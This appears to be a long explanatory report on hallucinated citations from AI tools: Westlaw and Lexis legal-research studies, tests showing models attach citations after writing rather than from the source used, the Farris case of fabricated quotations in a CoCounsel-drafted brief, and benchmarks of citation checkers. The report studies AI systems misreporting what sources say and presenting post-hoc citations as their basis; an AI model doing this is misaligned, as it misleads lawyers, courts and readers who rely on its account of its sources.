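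A model given the right judicial opinion must still work out whose view each passage states, because judges set out each side's arguments and the lower court's ruling before they give their own. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research credited the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* with a position on intellectual property that the defendant company had taken. It also cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court had held. Magesh and colleagues add that a model may follow a general rule common in its training text even when a retrieved passage contains an exception.

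Filtering citations after an answer is written can hide bad law without removing it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's tool wrote its sentences first and added citations afterwards, leaving out any case that KeyCite had flagged as bad law. In one answer, the tool stated a rule with a proper citation, then an exception without one. The exception came from a Missouri decision that a higher court had overruled on that point. If they are right, the filter removed the citation but left the bad law in the answer, so the reader had no source to check.

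### Correct citations and used citations

Suppose a model learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, writes this from memory, and then cites a retrieved page that agrees. The citation is correct, but the model did not use the page. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and helped to produce it. They call writing the answer first and finding a source afterwards "post-rationalization". Some systems do this by design, using a separate search to add citations to a finished answer. Other systems have the model cite as it writes, but the text looks the same whether or not the model used the source.

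Wallat and colleagues devised a test to tell the two apart. They had Command R+, a model trained for retrieval grounding, answer each question from five Wikipedia passages. They then took a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a passage that the model had not cited for that statement, and asked again. The phrase supports nothing by itself, so adding it should not make the model cite the passage. But among answers that repeated the phrase, Command R+ cited the altered passage 12% of the time if it was chosen at random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

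Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. When asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article was still in the prompt.

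They also added a control, because a model might cite the altered passage for other reasons:

effect of planting = P(cites the passage | words added) − P(cites the passage | no words added)

On one set of questions, the model cited the altered passage for 52 of 371 statements and the unaltered passage for none, a difference of 14.0 percentage points. The difference was 9.1 and 14.8 points on two other sets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9 points on a set based on other web pages. Comparing against unaltered passages as a control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited these somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time with the added words, and 100% of the time without them, because the test had selected passages that the model cited. Wallat and colleagues ran no such control, so their 55% may be too high.

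Both experiments show that a few matching words can be enough to make a model cite a document. The drop from 57% to 14% does not mean that models have improved, because the two teams used different models and chose the phrases differently, and Wallat and colleagues excluded answers that did not repeat the phrase, about a third of the total. Neither experiment proves that the original answers came from memory. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added words do not change how the model arrives at its answer.

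A reader who only wants to know whether a claim is true can ignore this distinction if the cited passage supports the claim, but it helps predict when the system will fail. A model that answers from memory and cites by matching words will look reliable as long as its memory agrees with the documents. If a court overrules a case, the model may repeat the old rule and cite a newer decision that uses the same vocabulary.

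### Testing the commercial legal tools

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 legal questions and publicly registered them in March 2024, before running the main test. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Seventy concerned differences between courts or changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI, two products from Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, and GPT-4 without retrieval. People with legal training graded every answer by hand. Another grader assessed a sample of 48 answers without seeing the first grades and agreed with 85.4% of them.

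The study classed an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. Refusals, and correct answers without proper citations, counted as incomplete.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 175 |
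| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 |

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4. Ask Practical Law AI had a hallucination rate similar to Lexis+ AI's partly because it left so many answers incomplete. Excluding incomplete answers, it hallucinated in about 46% of its answers, compared with 21% for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, and longer answers have more room for errors.

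These percentages are not rates of fabricated citations. Of ten Westlaw errors that Magesh and colleagues describe in detail, most misreported what a real court had decided. None involved an invented case, although one involved an invented paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules.

The vendors objected on several grounds. The first version of the study covered only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) pointed out that the study had compared its results with an executive's claim about a different product, AI-Assisted Research. The complaint was fair, but Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research three times. It gave them access after the first version appeared, and the tool had the highest hallucination rate of the three.

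Mike Dahn, who ran Westlaw's product management, replied for Thomson Reuters that the tool was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests. He suggested that the study had used types of questions that customers rarely ask. Unusual questions are unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the products did best on questions with false premises and hallucination rates were also high on general research questions. But the mix of questions does affect the overall rate, and his post did not include the company's test questions.

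LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* said instead that the company's promise was "not perfection" but that all linked citations were "hallucination-free". On the narrowest reading, that means only that each link leads to a real document, a standard the Wilgarten answer would meet.

The figures are also old. The researchers collected the answers between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after they finished testing the first. A 2025 journal version by Magesh and colleagues reports the same results, so its date makes them look more recent than they are. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading them with caution for this reason.

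A later independent test left out the products that most need retesting. In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* report compared three smaller legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and a group of lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. Accuracy, meaning a correct answer with no errors, made up half of each score. All four AI products outscored the lawyers and finished within four points of each other, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Alexi's announcement on Business Wire gives the tool's accuracy as 80%, compared with 71% for the lawyers.

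Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing from the test. At least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results published, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published results will tend to make the industry look better than it is. The test suggests that legal AI has become more useful since 2024, but it can't show whether Westlaw's and Lexis's tools have become more accurate.

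### What happens when people use the tools

Magesh and colleagues graded the software's unedited answers, whereas Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, graded work that people had produced with AI and could correct before handing it in. In October 2024, 127 law students each completed six assignments, such as a legal memo, a motion and a letter about a non-compete agreement. They did two without AI, two with Vincent AI (a legal tool that uses retrieval) and two with o1-preview (an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering). The graders did not know which tool a student had used.

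| Condition | Hallucinations found | Gain in quality, four of six tasks | Time saved, five of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | – | – |
| Vincent AI | 3 | 8% to 15% | 14% to 37% |
| o1-preview | 11 | 10% to 28% | 12% to 28% |

The hallucination counts come from Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*, and the other figures come from LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). Both articles describe the paper's first version, from March 2025. Productivity, measured as quality divided by time, rose by 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and by 34% to 140% with o1-preview. The published version gives 50% to 130% for the two tools together.

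The tools mostly improved clarity, organisation and professionalism. Neither consistently improved accuracy, and Vincent AI lowered it on one assignment. Only o1-preview deepened the legal analysis, and it did so on three assignments, but Vincent AI produced fewer hallucinations.

The difference between three and four hallucinations is far too small to show that Vincent AI beats unaided work. If every student finished, each condition had 254 assignments, so hallucinations were rare in all of them. The gap between three and eleven is more suggestive, and Johnston's *Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)* quotes a consistent observation that o1-preview sometimes produced "entirely fabricated" cases. But the tools also ran on different OpenAI models; Vincent AI used GPT-4o, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024). The entry also shows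 that students reported their own times and that the researchers registered the trial about six weeks after it ended.

The trial can't show how many errors the students caught. Vincent AI may have made few errors, or it may have made many that were easy to fix because it linked to its sources. The second explanation would be less reassuring for busy lawyers, because catching the errors would depend on someone opening the links.

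### *United States v. Farris*

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) describes a lawyer who did not properly check a legal tool's work. A federal trial court had appointed Steven Howe to defend John Farris, who pleaded guilty and received a longer recommended sentence for leading others in drug trafficking. Howe appealed that increase. The judges became suspicious because the file of his main brief was named "CoCounsel Skill Results", after Westlaw's AI platform.

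The judges then found three quotations that did not appear in the sources cited. One was attributed to the official commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines, and the other two to real Sixth Circuit cases, *United States v. Washington* and *United States v. Anthony*. The judges searched other authorities for similar wording and found none, so these did not seem to be real quotations with the wrong source attached.

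The brief also misstated both cases. It claimed that the court in *Washington* had reversed the same kind of increase on similar facts, and quoted it as holding that "simply facilitating the offense without exercising decision-making authority is insufficient". The court had actually upheld the increase. In *Anthony* it did overturn one, but only because of how the trial court had counted the participants. Howe's brief said there was no evidence that the defendant in *Anthony* had directed anyone, but that defendant had conceded doing so.

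When the judges demanded an explanation, Howe said that a member of his staff had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel to create a first draft, which he then worked on for six hours. He said he used the same process for the reply brief. He conceded that the AI had produced the false quotations and that he had not adequately verified its work. His office had acquired CoCounsel only in August 2025, so he was using a newer product than the ones Magesh and colleagues tested.

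The judges acknowledged his candour and his 40-year career without discipline, but held that citing real authorities "does not absolve him". They refused him payment for the appeal, removed him from the case and sent the opinion to the bodies that could discipline him. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

The opinion does not establish whether CoCounsel retrieved *Washington* and *Anthony* and misread them, or wrote about them from memory. These problems need different fixes, but the brief would have looked the same to Howe either way. Six hours of editing did not expose the errors because improving a draft does not require comparing it with its sources.

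### Scientific literature and research agents

The best-known comparison in science is *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024), which tests a system that searches 45 million open-access papers and drafts an answer from the passages it finds. The model then criticises its draft, searches again if necessary and revises. When asked for recent literature, GPT-4o without retrieval fabricated 78% to 90% of its citations, while OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as those of human experts. Experts preferred answers from OpenScholar's small, eight-billion-parameter model to answers written by other experts 51% of the time. They preferred GPT-4o's answers to the expert-written ones 70% of the time when it ran within the same system and 32% of the time when it ran alone.

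The same model did much better with retrieval, so the gain did not come from a better model. But OpenScholar's last step adds citations to claims that still lack them. These citations may well be correct, but the model did not necessarily use the cited passages to write the claims.

Deep-research agents plan and run many searches before they write a long report. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the sources cited by these agents and by AI search engines supported the statements attached to them. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the systems. The agents often cited many sources, but large shares of their statements had no support in those sources. An automated grader made many of these judgements, so the exact figures depend on its accuracy, and newer agents may do better.

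Training an agent to find correct answers does not seem to fix its citations. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding correct final answers. The agents followed the planted words about as often as the original model did, and one followed them slightly more often. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more. But Khan and Bhuyan turned off the agents' search and gave every model the same passages, so the result is weak evidence of how the agents cite sources they have chosen themselves. It still suggests that developers will have to reward accurate citation separately.

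### Which false citations are left

Retrieval reduces fabricated citations most, because it gives the model real sources to cite. It also reduces corrupted citations if software copies the details from a database record. Both protections are incomplete unless the system also stops the model from citing sources it did not retrieve. The orthopaedic answers described earlier still contained wrong titles and PubMed IDs, even though ChatGPT could search. A system that searches the open web may also retrieve someone else's fabricated reference, such as one of the false entries in Google Scholar.

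Unsupported citations and bad authority are much harder to remove with retrieval, because a real document can still be irrelevant, overruled or misread. False quotations should be rarer when the prompt contains the true wording, but *Farris* shows that a product from a major legal publisher can still produce them.

Retrieval can link to the right opinion, but someone still has to check the brief against it. A lawyer with 30 citations and an hour before the deadline has two minutes for each.

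## Automated checks that a cited work exists

A citation checker looks up references much faster than a lawyer or reviewer can, and flags any that match no record or whose details differ from the record it finds. The better checkers catch most invented references but also flag some correct ones. Because correct references far outnumber invented ones, even a fairly accurate checker can produce mostly false alarms.

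### From a reference to a verdict

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCiteChecker*, divide the job into three steps. The software extracts each reference from a PDF, labels its parts (title, authors, year and so on), and searches databases for a matching record. Their checker compares only titles, because references often shorten authors' names, abbreviate journals and omit the DOI. It accepts a title that is at least 90% similar to one in a database, where

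similarity = 1 − (characters inserted, deleted or replaced) / (length of the longer title)

Suppose a reference calls the invented hip-fracture paper "Early Surgery for Hip Fracture" instead of "Early Surgery after Hip Fracture". Changing one title into the other takes three single-character edits, and the longer title has 32 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 3/32, or about 0.91. If a database held the true title, the checker would accept the wrong one. It would also accept the true title with the wrong authors. But its standard databases (ACL Anthology, arXiv and DBLP) focus on computing, physics and mathematics rather than medicine, so it would probably flag even a correct reference to this paper.

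Other checkers compare more fields. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, tested one from AtomGPT, a web platform for scientific AI. A language model labels the fields, and the software then finds the closest papers in Semantic Scholar, a free index of more than 200 million papers. It scores each field from 0 to 100 and combines the results:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

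A reference that scores at least 80 is "verified", one from 60 to 79 is "partial", and anything lower is "likely hallucinated". A reference with the right title and journal but entirely wrong authors would score 75, which is "partial". A wrong journal lowers the score by at most 15 points, so a reference with no other error is still "verified", and a wrong year doesn't lower it at all. If the software fails to extract the authors, it uses the title score in their place, so a reference with invented authors could score 100.

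Neralla and colleagues ran the checker on the 100 hallucinated references that GPTZero had found in NeurIPS papers. It labelled 66 "likely hallucinated", 28 "partial" and 6 "verified". The fakes were usually identifiable from their listed authors, since many of the titles closely resembled real ones. The test included no correct references, so a program that flagged everything would have got a perfect score.

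Some checkers use a language model for the final comparison. The checker in *CiteCheck* (2026) retrieves the closest publication and uses a model to judge whether it matches the reference. Others use fixed rules. One of these, bibtex-updater, first looks for obvious faults such as a future date or a DOI that doesn't resolve. It then searches several databases, picks the best match and compares it with the reference field by field. It can also leave a reference undecided, for example when a lookup fails.

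The table shows how well two kinds of checker caught different errors in HALLMARK, the benchmark by Kim and colleagues. GPT-5.1 could not search, so it judged each reference from memory.

| Error | Invented example | What exposes it | Caught by bibtex-updater | Caught by GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The work does not exist | "Hip Fracture Surgery at Weekends" | No database has the title | 100% | 93.4% |
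| The DOI does not exist | The 2019 paper with a made-up DOI | The DOI server finds no record | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong authors | The 2019 paper, credited to other surgeons | Comparing the authors | 98.5% | 44.8% |
| Title wrong by a word or two | "Early Surgery for Hip Fracture" | Comparing titles strictly | 88.5% | 57.7% |
| Wrong venue | The 2019 paper in a different real journal | Comparing the venue | 44.7% | 85.1% |
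| Missing co-authors | A paper by six people, credited to two | Comparing the whole author list | 21.9% | – |

GPT-5.1's success at catching wrong venues is less impressive because it also flagged 41% of the correct references. The rates for bibtex-updater count references it could not decide on as accepted, which partly explains its low scores on wrong venues and missing co-authors.

Most of the errors in HALLMARK are artificial, so Kim and colleagues also tried bibtex-updater on 341 references that ChatGPT had written for Walters and Wilder's 2023 study. The tool caught all 139 invented works but only three of the 12 real works with wrong authors. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the 98.5% in the table is too high for corrupted citations from a chatbot.

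### What HALLMARK measured

HALLMARK contains 2,526 references, of which 1,036 are sound and 1,490 have one of 14 types of error. Nearly all the sound references are to papers from five machine-learning and AI conferences between 2021 and 2023. Kim and colleagues made most of the bad references by altering real ones or having a language model invent them, and took 108 from documented cases. The results below come from a subset of 1,119 references. The detection rate is the share of bad references that a checker flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of sound references that it flags.

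| Checker | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 0.218 | 0.043 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no tools | 0.476 | 0.050 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no tools | 0.906 | 0.154 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no tools | 0.916 | 0.161 |
| GPT-5.1, no tools | 0.837 | 0.411 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no tools | 0.911 | 0.702 |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 0.967 | 0.478 |
| bibtex-updater | 0.820 | 0.051 |
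| Cascade: bibtex-updater, then Sonnet 4.6 | 0.990 | 0.037 |

A DOI lookup misses most bad references because many have no DOI or use one that belongs to a real work. Among the models without tools, the extremes are Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepts about half the bad references, and DeepSeek-V3.2, which flags most of the sound ones. These figures can change quickly. Opus 4.7's false-positive rate rose from 0.072 in May 2026 to 0.154 in September with the same prompt and settings. Rewording the prompt moved some models' rates by 10 to 37 percentage points.

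The cascade did best by a wide margin. First, bibtex-updater classified 882 of the 1,119 references and passed the other 237 to Sonnet 4.6, which could make up to five lookups for each. Sonnet classified 151 of them as bad and two as sound, and left 84 undecided, which the table counts as flagged. Flagging all 237 without running Sonnet would have changed only two verdicts, so the cascade's low false-positive rate comes almost entirely from bibtex-updater.

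Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, and the benchmark's error types partly mirror the checks the tool performs. They therefore treat its results, and the cascade's, as an upper bound. They also included a paper as sound only if at least two databases listed its title, which favours any checker that searches databases. There is some evidence that the tool was not simply fitted to the benchmark's labels. A later audit found that the benchmark had mislabelled 52 real papers as fake, and bibtex-updater had accepted 40 of them.

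The cascade did less well outside machine learning. On a set that included 152 real biomedical papers with carefully cleaned details, its detection rate was 0.975, but its false-positive rate was 0.189, about five times its rate in machine learning. Used alone, bibtex-updater left 71% of the real papers undecided.

### When most flags are false alarms

More than half the references in HALLMARK are bad, but in real papers the share is far lower. A checker's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on that share:

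precision = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here d is the detection rate, f the false-positive rate and p the share of references that are bad. Suppose p is 2%, so that 20 of every 1,000 references are bad. With a detection rate of 0.476 and a false-positive rate of 0.050, Gemini 2.5 Pro would flag about 9.5 of the bad references and 49 of the 980 sound ones, for a precision of 9.5/58.5, or about 16%. DeepSeek-V3.2 would flag about 18 bad references and 688 sound ones, for a precision of under 3%. The cascade would flag nearly all 20 bad references and about 36 sound ones, for a precision of about 35%.

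Someone has to check each flag. The next table applies these rates to a conference with 10,000 submissions of 50 references each, assuming that 2% of references are again bad and that one person spends three minutes checking each flagged reference.

| Checker | References flagged | Precision | Hours of checking | Bad references missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29,260 | 16% | 1,463 | 5,240 |
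| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84,520 | 11% | 4,226 | 940 |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 243,890 | 4% | 12,195 | 330 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 353,090 | 3% | 17,655 | 890 |
| Cascade | 28,030 | 35% | 1,402 | 100 |
| No software: people check everything | – | – | 25,000 | – |

DeepSeek-V3.2 would save less than a third of the work of checking everything by hand. The cascade would need fewer than nine minutes of checking per submission, which seems manageable when spread over thousands of reviewers. But with its biomedical error rates, the total checking time would rise to about 5,100 hours and precision would fall to about 10%.

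Even the cascade's flags would be a poor basis for automatic rejection. A paper with 50 sound references would get nearly two false flags on average. If the errors were independent, about 85% of such papers would get at least one.

The 2% is also uncertain. It is close to the 2.2% that Zhao and colleagues estimated for manuscripts rejected by arXiv's moderators, but their estimate for all arXiv papers was only 0.39%. At that rate, the cascade's precision would be just over 9%. When Kim and colleagues measured real submissions, they found a rate indistinguishable from zero. A wider definition that included wrong venues and author lists would raise the share of bad references, since people often make these mistakes without AI, but a conference may not want to spend its reviewers' time on them.

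### Why sound references get flagged

A missing record is weak evidence that a paper does not exist, because every database has gaps. arXiv, for example, lacks many journal articles. Kim and colleagues searched Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv for the same references and compared three rules for flagging a title:

| Flag the reference if | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any database lacks the title | 0.835 | 0.729 |
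| Most of the databases lack it | 0.417 | 0.201 |
| All three lack it | 0.251 | 0.049 |

Flagging a reference only when all three databases lack its title removes most of the false alarms, but it catches few errors other than invented titles, because a real title with the wrong venue still matches a record. A better rule is to flag a reference if every database lacks it or a record contradicts it, and to leave it undecided if only one database lacks it.

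Language models with search tools often flag a reference as soon as one search finds nothing. Giving Sonnet 4.6 access to bibtex-updater raised its false-positive rate, the share of sound references it wrongly flagged, from 12.7% to 43.1%. GPT-5.1 had a rate of 47.0% with the same tool, but only 4.5% on the ChatGPT set, where the sound references were journal articles that the databases covered well. The problem therefore lies in how models handle incomplete results rather than in search itself.

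A search can also fail because a database is overloaded or refuses access, and a checker may treat the failed search as a missing record. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, 53.7% of references had at least one lookup that never finished. Using proper access keys and sending requests more slowly cut that share to 10.0%, and the run took less time because the software no longer kept retrying.

A model without search has little information about work published after its training data ends, and many models classify unfamiliar papers as fake. GPT-5.1's false-positive rate rose from 41% for papers from 2021 to 2023 to 76% for papers from 2024 and 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 10% to 60%. The rates for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 barely changed, perhaps because these models classified unfamiliar papers more accurately or because their training data included these papers.

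Databases can take weeks or months to add new preprints, so searching them does not fully prevent false alarms about recent papers. HALLMARK includes 35 real preprints from February 2026, and 15 of the 18 checkers with detailed results wrongly flagged all of them. Kim and colleagues also tried telling models to answer "uncertain" about papers that might be too new for them. GPT-5.1 then raised no false alarms on the recent papers it judged, but it answered "uncertain" for 94% of the recent papers and 53% of the older ones.

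Authors who cite new or poorly indexed work are therefore the most likely to face false alarms. Across the same 18 checkers, the average false-positive rate was 0.44 for ICML papers but only 0.09 for papers from CVPR, a computer vision conference. The ICML records had no DOIs, while all the CVPR records did.

### Two other comparisons

*CiteAudit* tests checkers on 6,475 real references and 2,967 fake ones, far more than HALLMARK. It also introduces a checker that divides the work among five AI agents. One extracts the reference, one looks for it among already verified records, two search the web and scholarly databases, and the last decides whether it is real. According to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*, this checker was 97.2% accurate and took about two seconds to process ten references. GPT-5.2 flagged nearly half of the real references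 as fake, much like GPT-5.1 in HALLMARK.

Even with 97.2% accuracy, most of the checker's flags could be wrong. If it were equally accurate on real and fake references, and 2% of references were fake, about 41% of its flags would be correct. The team that built the checker also built the test, as with HALLMARK's cascade.

*CiteAudit* offers some evidence that its generated fake citations resemble those found in real manuscripts. GPTZero's checker caught 72.4% of each set, which contained 2,500 generated fakes and 467 fakes from real manuscripts respectively. This evidence is limited, because a checker could catch different kinds of errors in each set at the same rate.

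In July 2026, Badalova and Mayr ran a smaller but more practical test of five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had first confirmed by hand that 71 of the references were sound and 33 had problems.

| Tool | Problems caught, of 33 | Sound references flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
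| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Even the tool with the fewest false alarms flagged 28% of the sound references. HalRef flagged a slightly larger share of the sound references than of the bad ones, so its flags were no better than chance on this sample. It was designed for papers in the ACL conference format, which may have hurt its results. If 2% of references were bad, no more than 5% of the references flagged by any of the five tools would actually be bad.

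Three documents are too few to rank the tools, but these results are probably closer than the cascade's to what an ordinary user would see. HALLMARK supplies references with their fields already labelled, but these tools often had to extract references from PDFs, and Badalova and Mayr found that extraction errors were common.

### Screening at ICLR and ACL

ICLR's software searched several databases and the web for the references in 19,525 submissions. Area chairs and then program chairs checked what it flagged. If they rejected a paper without further review (a desk rejection) because of hallucinated references, its authors could appeal.

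ICLR did not report how many papers it rejected for hallucinated references, but it desk-rejected only 779 for all procedural and content violations. GPTZero reported scanning 300 of the submissions and confirming a hallucinated reference in 50. If the same share of all submissions were affected, the total would be about 3,250. The 300 may not have been typical, and GPTZero uses a broad definition of a hallucinated reference. Some affected papers may also have been among the 5,042 that authors withdrew, and ICLR's screening may have missed many others.

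ACL ran the automated check on its accepted papers once they no longer had to be anonymous, and senior organisers confirmed each flag by hand. ACL then rejected more than 100 papers, although some of their authors might already have booked travel. It later decided that these papers had to go through the normal resubmission process.

Checking citations earlier can conflict with confidentiality, because many checkers send parts of the manuscript to outside services. HalluCiteChecker avoids this by running entirely on the user's laptop, using stored copies of its databases. This narrows its coverage, so it raises more false alarms in fields that its databases omit.

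An author who checks references before submission avoids this difficulty. The flags are also more likely to be right if the references came straight from a chatbot. Kim and colleagues calculate that Opus 4.7's precision rises from 10.7% when 2% of references are bad to 71.6% when 30% are. Seifi and Seyfi found that about 30% of references were bad when models worked from memory. The author may also be able to dismiss false alarms quickly because they have the cited papers to hand.

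### Legal citations and fakes inside databases

A legal checker can follow the same steps, using the volume, reporter and page to find the case. It must also compare the case name, because an invented case may carry a real case's citation. Here too, a loose comparison could mistake a fake case for a real one with a similar name. UNC Law Library points out that the fake *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* resembles the real *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings*. HALLMARK and the other tests above cover scientific references, so their error rates do not show how reliable a legal checker would be.

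Checkers also depend on databases being free of fakes. A checker that searched Westlaw or Lexis during the few days they held the text of *Varghese* could have found what looked like a real opinion.

Both companies now put a warning on decisions that discuss suspect citations. As of June 2026, Lexis also planned to show what was wrong with each citation. These measures help a lawyer who reads the page, but a simple text search can still mislead. A search for *Varghese* finds *Mata v. Avianca*, a real decision that describes *Varghese* as fake. A checker therefore has to find the record of the case itself, because a mention in another document doesn't show that the case exists.

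Google Scholar creates false entries from papers' reference lists, which causes the same problem for scientific references. Searching more widely reduces false alarms about obscure papers but makes the checker more likely to find a copy of the fake it is meant to catch. A publisher's page or the full text is much stronger evidence that a work exists than an entry showing only that someone cited it. HALLMARK is a weak test of this problem because most of its invented works are new and no one has had time to cite them.

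## Checking that the source says what is claimed

A citation checker passes any reference that matches a real record, even if the quotation attached to it is invented or the source does not support the claim. One court filing in Charlotin's database cites a real decision, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), with the right volume and page. But the opinion does not contain the words the filing quotes about a lawyer's duty to supervise, according to *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026).

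A support check can catch such errors in two ways. Quotation matching searches the source for the quoted words. Claim checking, which is much harder, tests whether the source supports a statement written in the writer's own words.

### Searching for the quoted words

To check a quotation, matching software first removes differences that don't matter, such as line breaks and the style of quotation marks, and then searches the source for the exact words. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, the software splits it there and looks for the pieces in order. Square brackets show where the writer changed something, so "[T]he" may match "the", and a bracketed word may replace a different one in the source.

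Each allowance lets some false quotations through. Suppose the invented hip-fracture paper contains the sentence "Early surgery did not shorten hospital stays". A summary could quote it as "Early surgery did … shorten hospital stays", and both pieces would match the paper's text.

Scanned documents need some leeway too, because software that reads page images can mistake "rn" for "m". But a general similarity threshold is risky. Deleting "not" and a space from the sentence about hospital stay removes only 4 of its 44 characters, so the altered quotation is still about 91% similar and would pass the 90% rule that HalluCiteChecker applies to titles. It is safer to allow only common scanning errors and flag every other missing or changed word.

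Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested whether AI agents could catch small changes to quotations in legal briefs. They replaced a word or two with synonyms, for example changing "falls within those carve-outs" to "resides within those exclusions". An agent running GPT-5 caught 95.2% of the altered quotations, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 caught 71.7%, and an agent running the small Qwen3-8B caught 31.0%. An exact text search against a clean copy of the opinion would catch any such change. The agents also found misquotations in briefs that lawyers had filed before chatbots existed. One brief quoted "so theoretical and broad" where the source had "so abstract and sweeping".

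Often the software has no clean copy of the source to search. Of the opinions the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. If the text is missing, the software should leave undecided whether the quotation is accurate.

Even an exact match may come from a judge's summary of one side's argument, the kind of passage that Westlaw's tool misread in *Bragg*.

### From an answer to single claims

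To check claims, a model first splits the answer into statements that can be true or false separately. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence that reports how often a genetic condition leads to disease in men and in women. The model splits this sentence into two claims, because a source might support one figure and not the other.

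The software then looks for the relevant passage in the cited source, and a model judges whether the passage entails the claim. A passage entails a claim if anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. The usual verdicts are that the source supports the claim, contradicts it, or does not contain enough information to decide.

Splitting a sentence into separate statements can change its meaning. If a qualifier such as "in patients over 70" is lost, the claim becomes broader than the writer's, and the checker may reject a sound sentence. In the test by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4 split 72 answers into 330 statements. A doctor found all 330 in the original answers and noticed six more that GPT-4 had left out.

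### Citation recall and precision

Two scores summarise the results. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that help support their claim. The table shows both scores for an invented four-sentence summary, whose sources are all invented too, including the 2019 hip-fracture paper.

| Sentence | What the cited sources contain | Claims fully backed | Citations that help |
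|---|---|---|---|
| Patients over 70 who had hip surgery within a day were less likely to die. | The 2019 paper found fewer deaths in this group. | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Early surgery also shortens hospital stays. | The 2019 paper found no shorter stays. A staffing survey did not cover length of stay. | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 |
| Nerve blocks reduce pain and confusion after the operation. | A small trial found less pain but did not measure confusion. | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
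| Patients wait longer for surgery in Sweden than in Norway. | A Swedish report gives an average of 30 hours. A Norwegian report gives 22. | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | | 3 of 5 | 4 of 6 |

Citation recall is 3/5 (60%), and citation precision is 4/6 (about 67%). A checker that tested one source at a time would reject the comparison of Sweden with Norway, because neither report supports it alone. Recall would then fall to 40% and precision to 33% for the same summary.

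Neither citation recall nor citation precision measures truth, since an unsupported claim may still be correct. Wu and colleagues point out that a system could get a perfect score just by quoting its sources word for word. Human graders used both measures in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). Bing Chat's citation recall was 58.7%, and citation precision averaged 74.5% across the search engines tested.

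### SourceCheckup

Wu and colleagues automated this kind of grading for medical answers with SourceCheckup. The figures here come from their February 2024 preprint. They collected 1,200 web pages from the Mayo Clinic's patient information, the clinical reference UpToDate and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. GPT-4 wrote a question from each page, and five models answered it and listed their sources. GPT-4 then split the answers into statements and compared each with every source in the same answer. A statement counted as supported if at least one source backed it.

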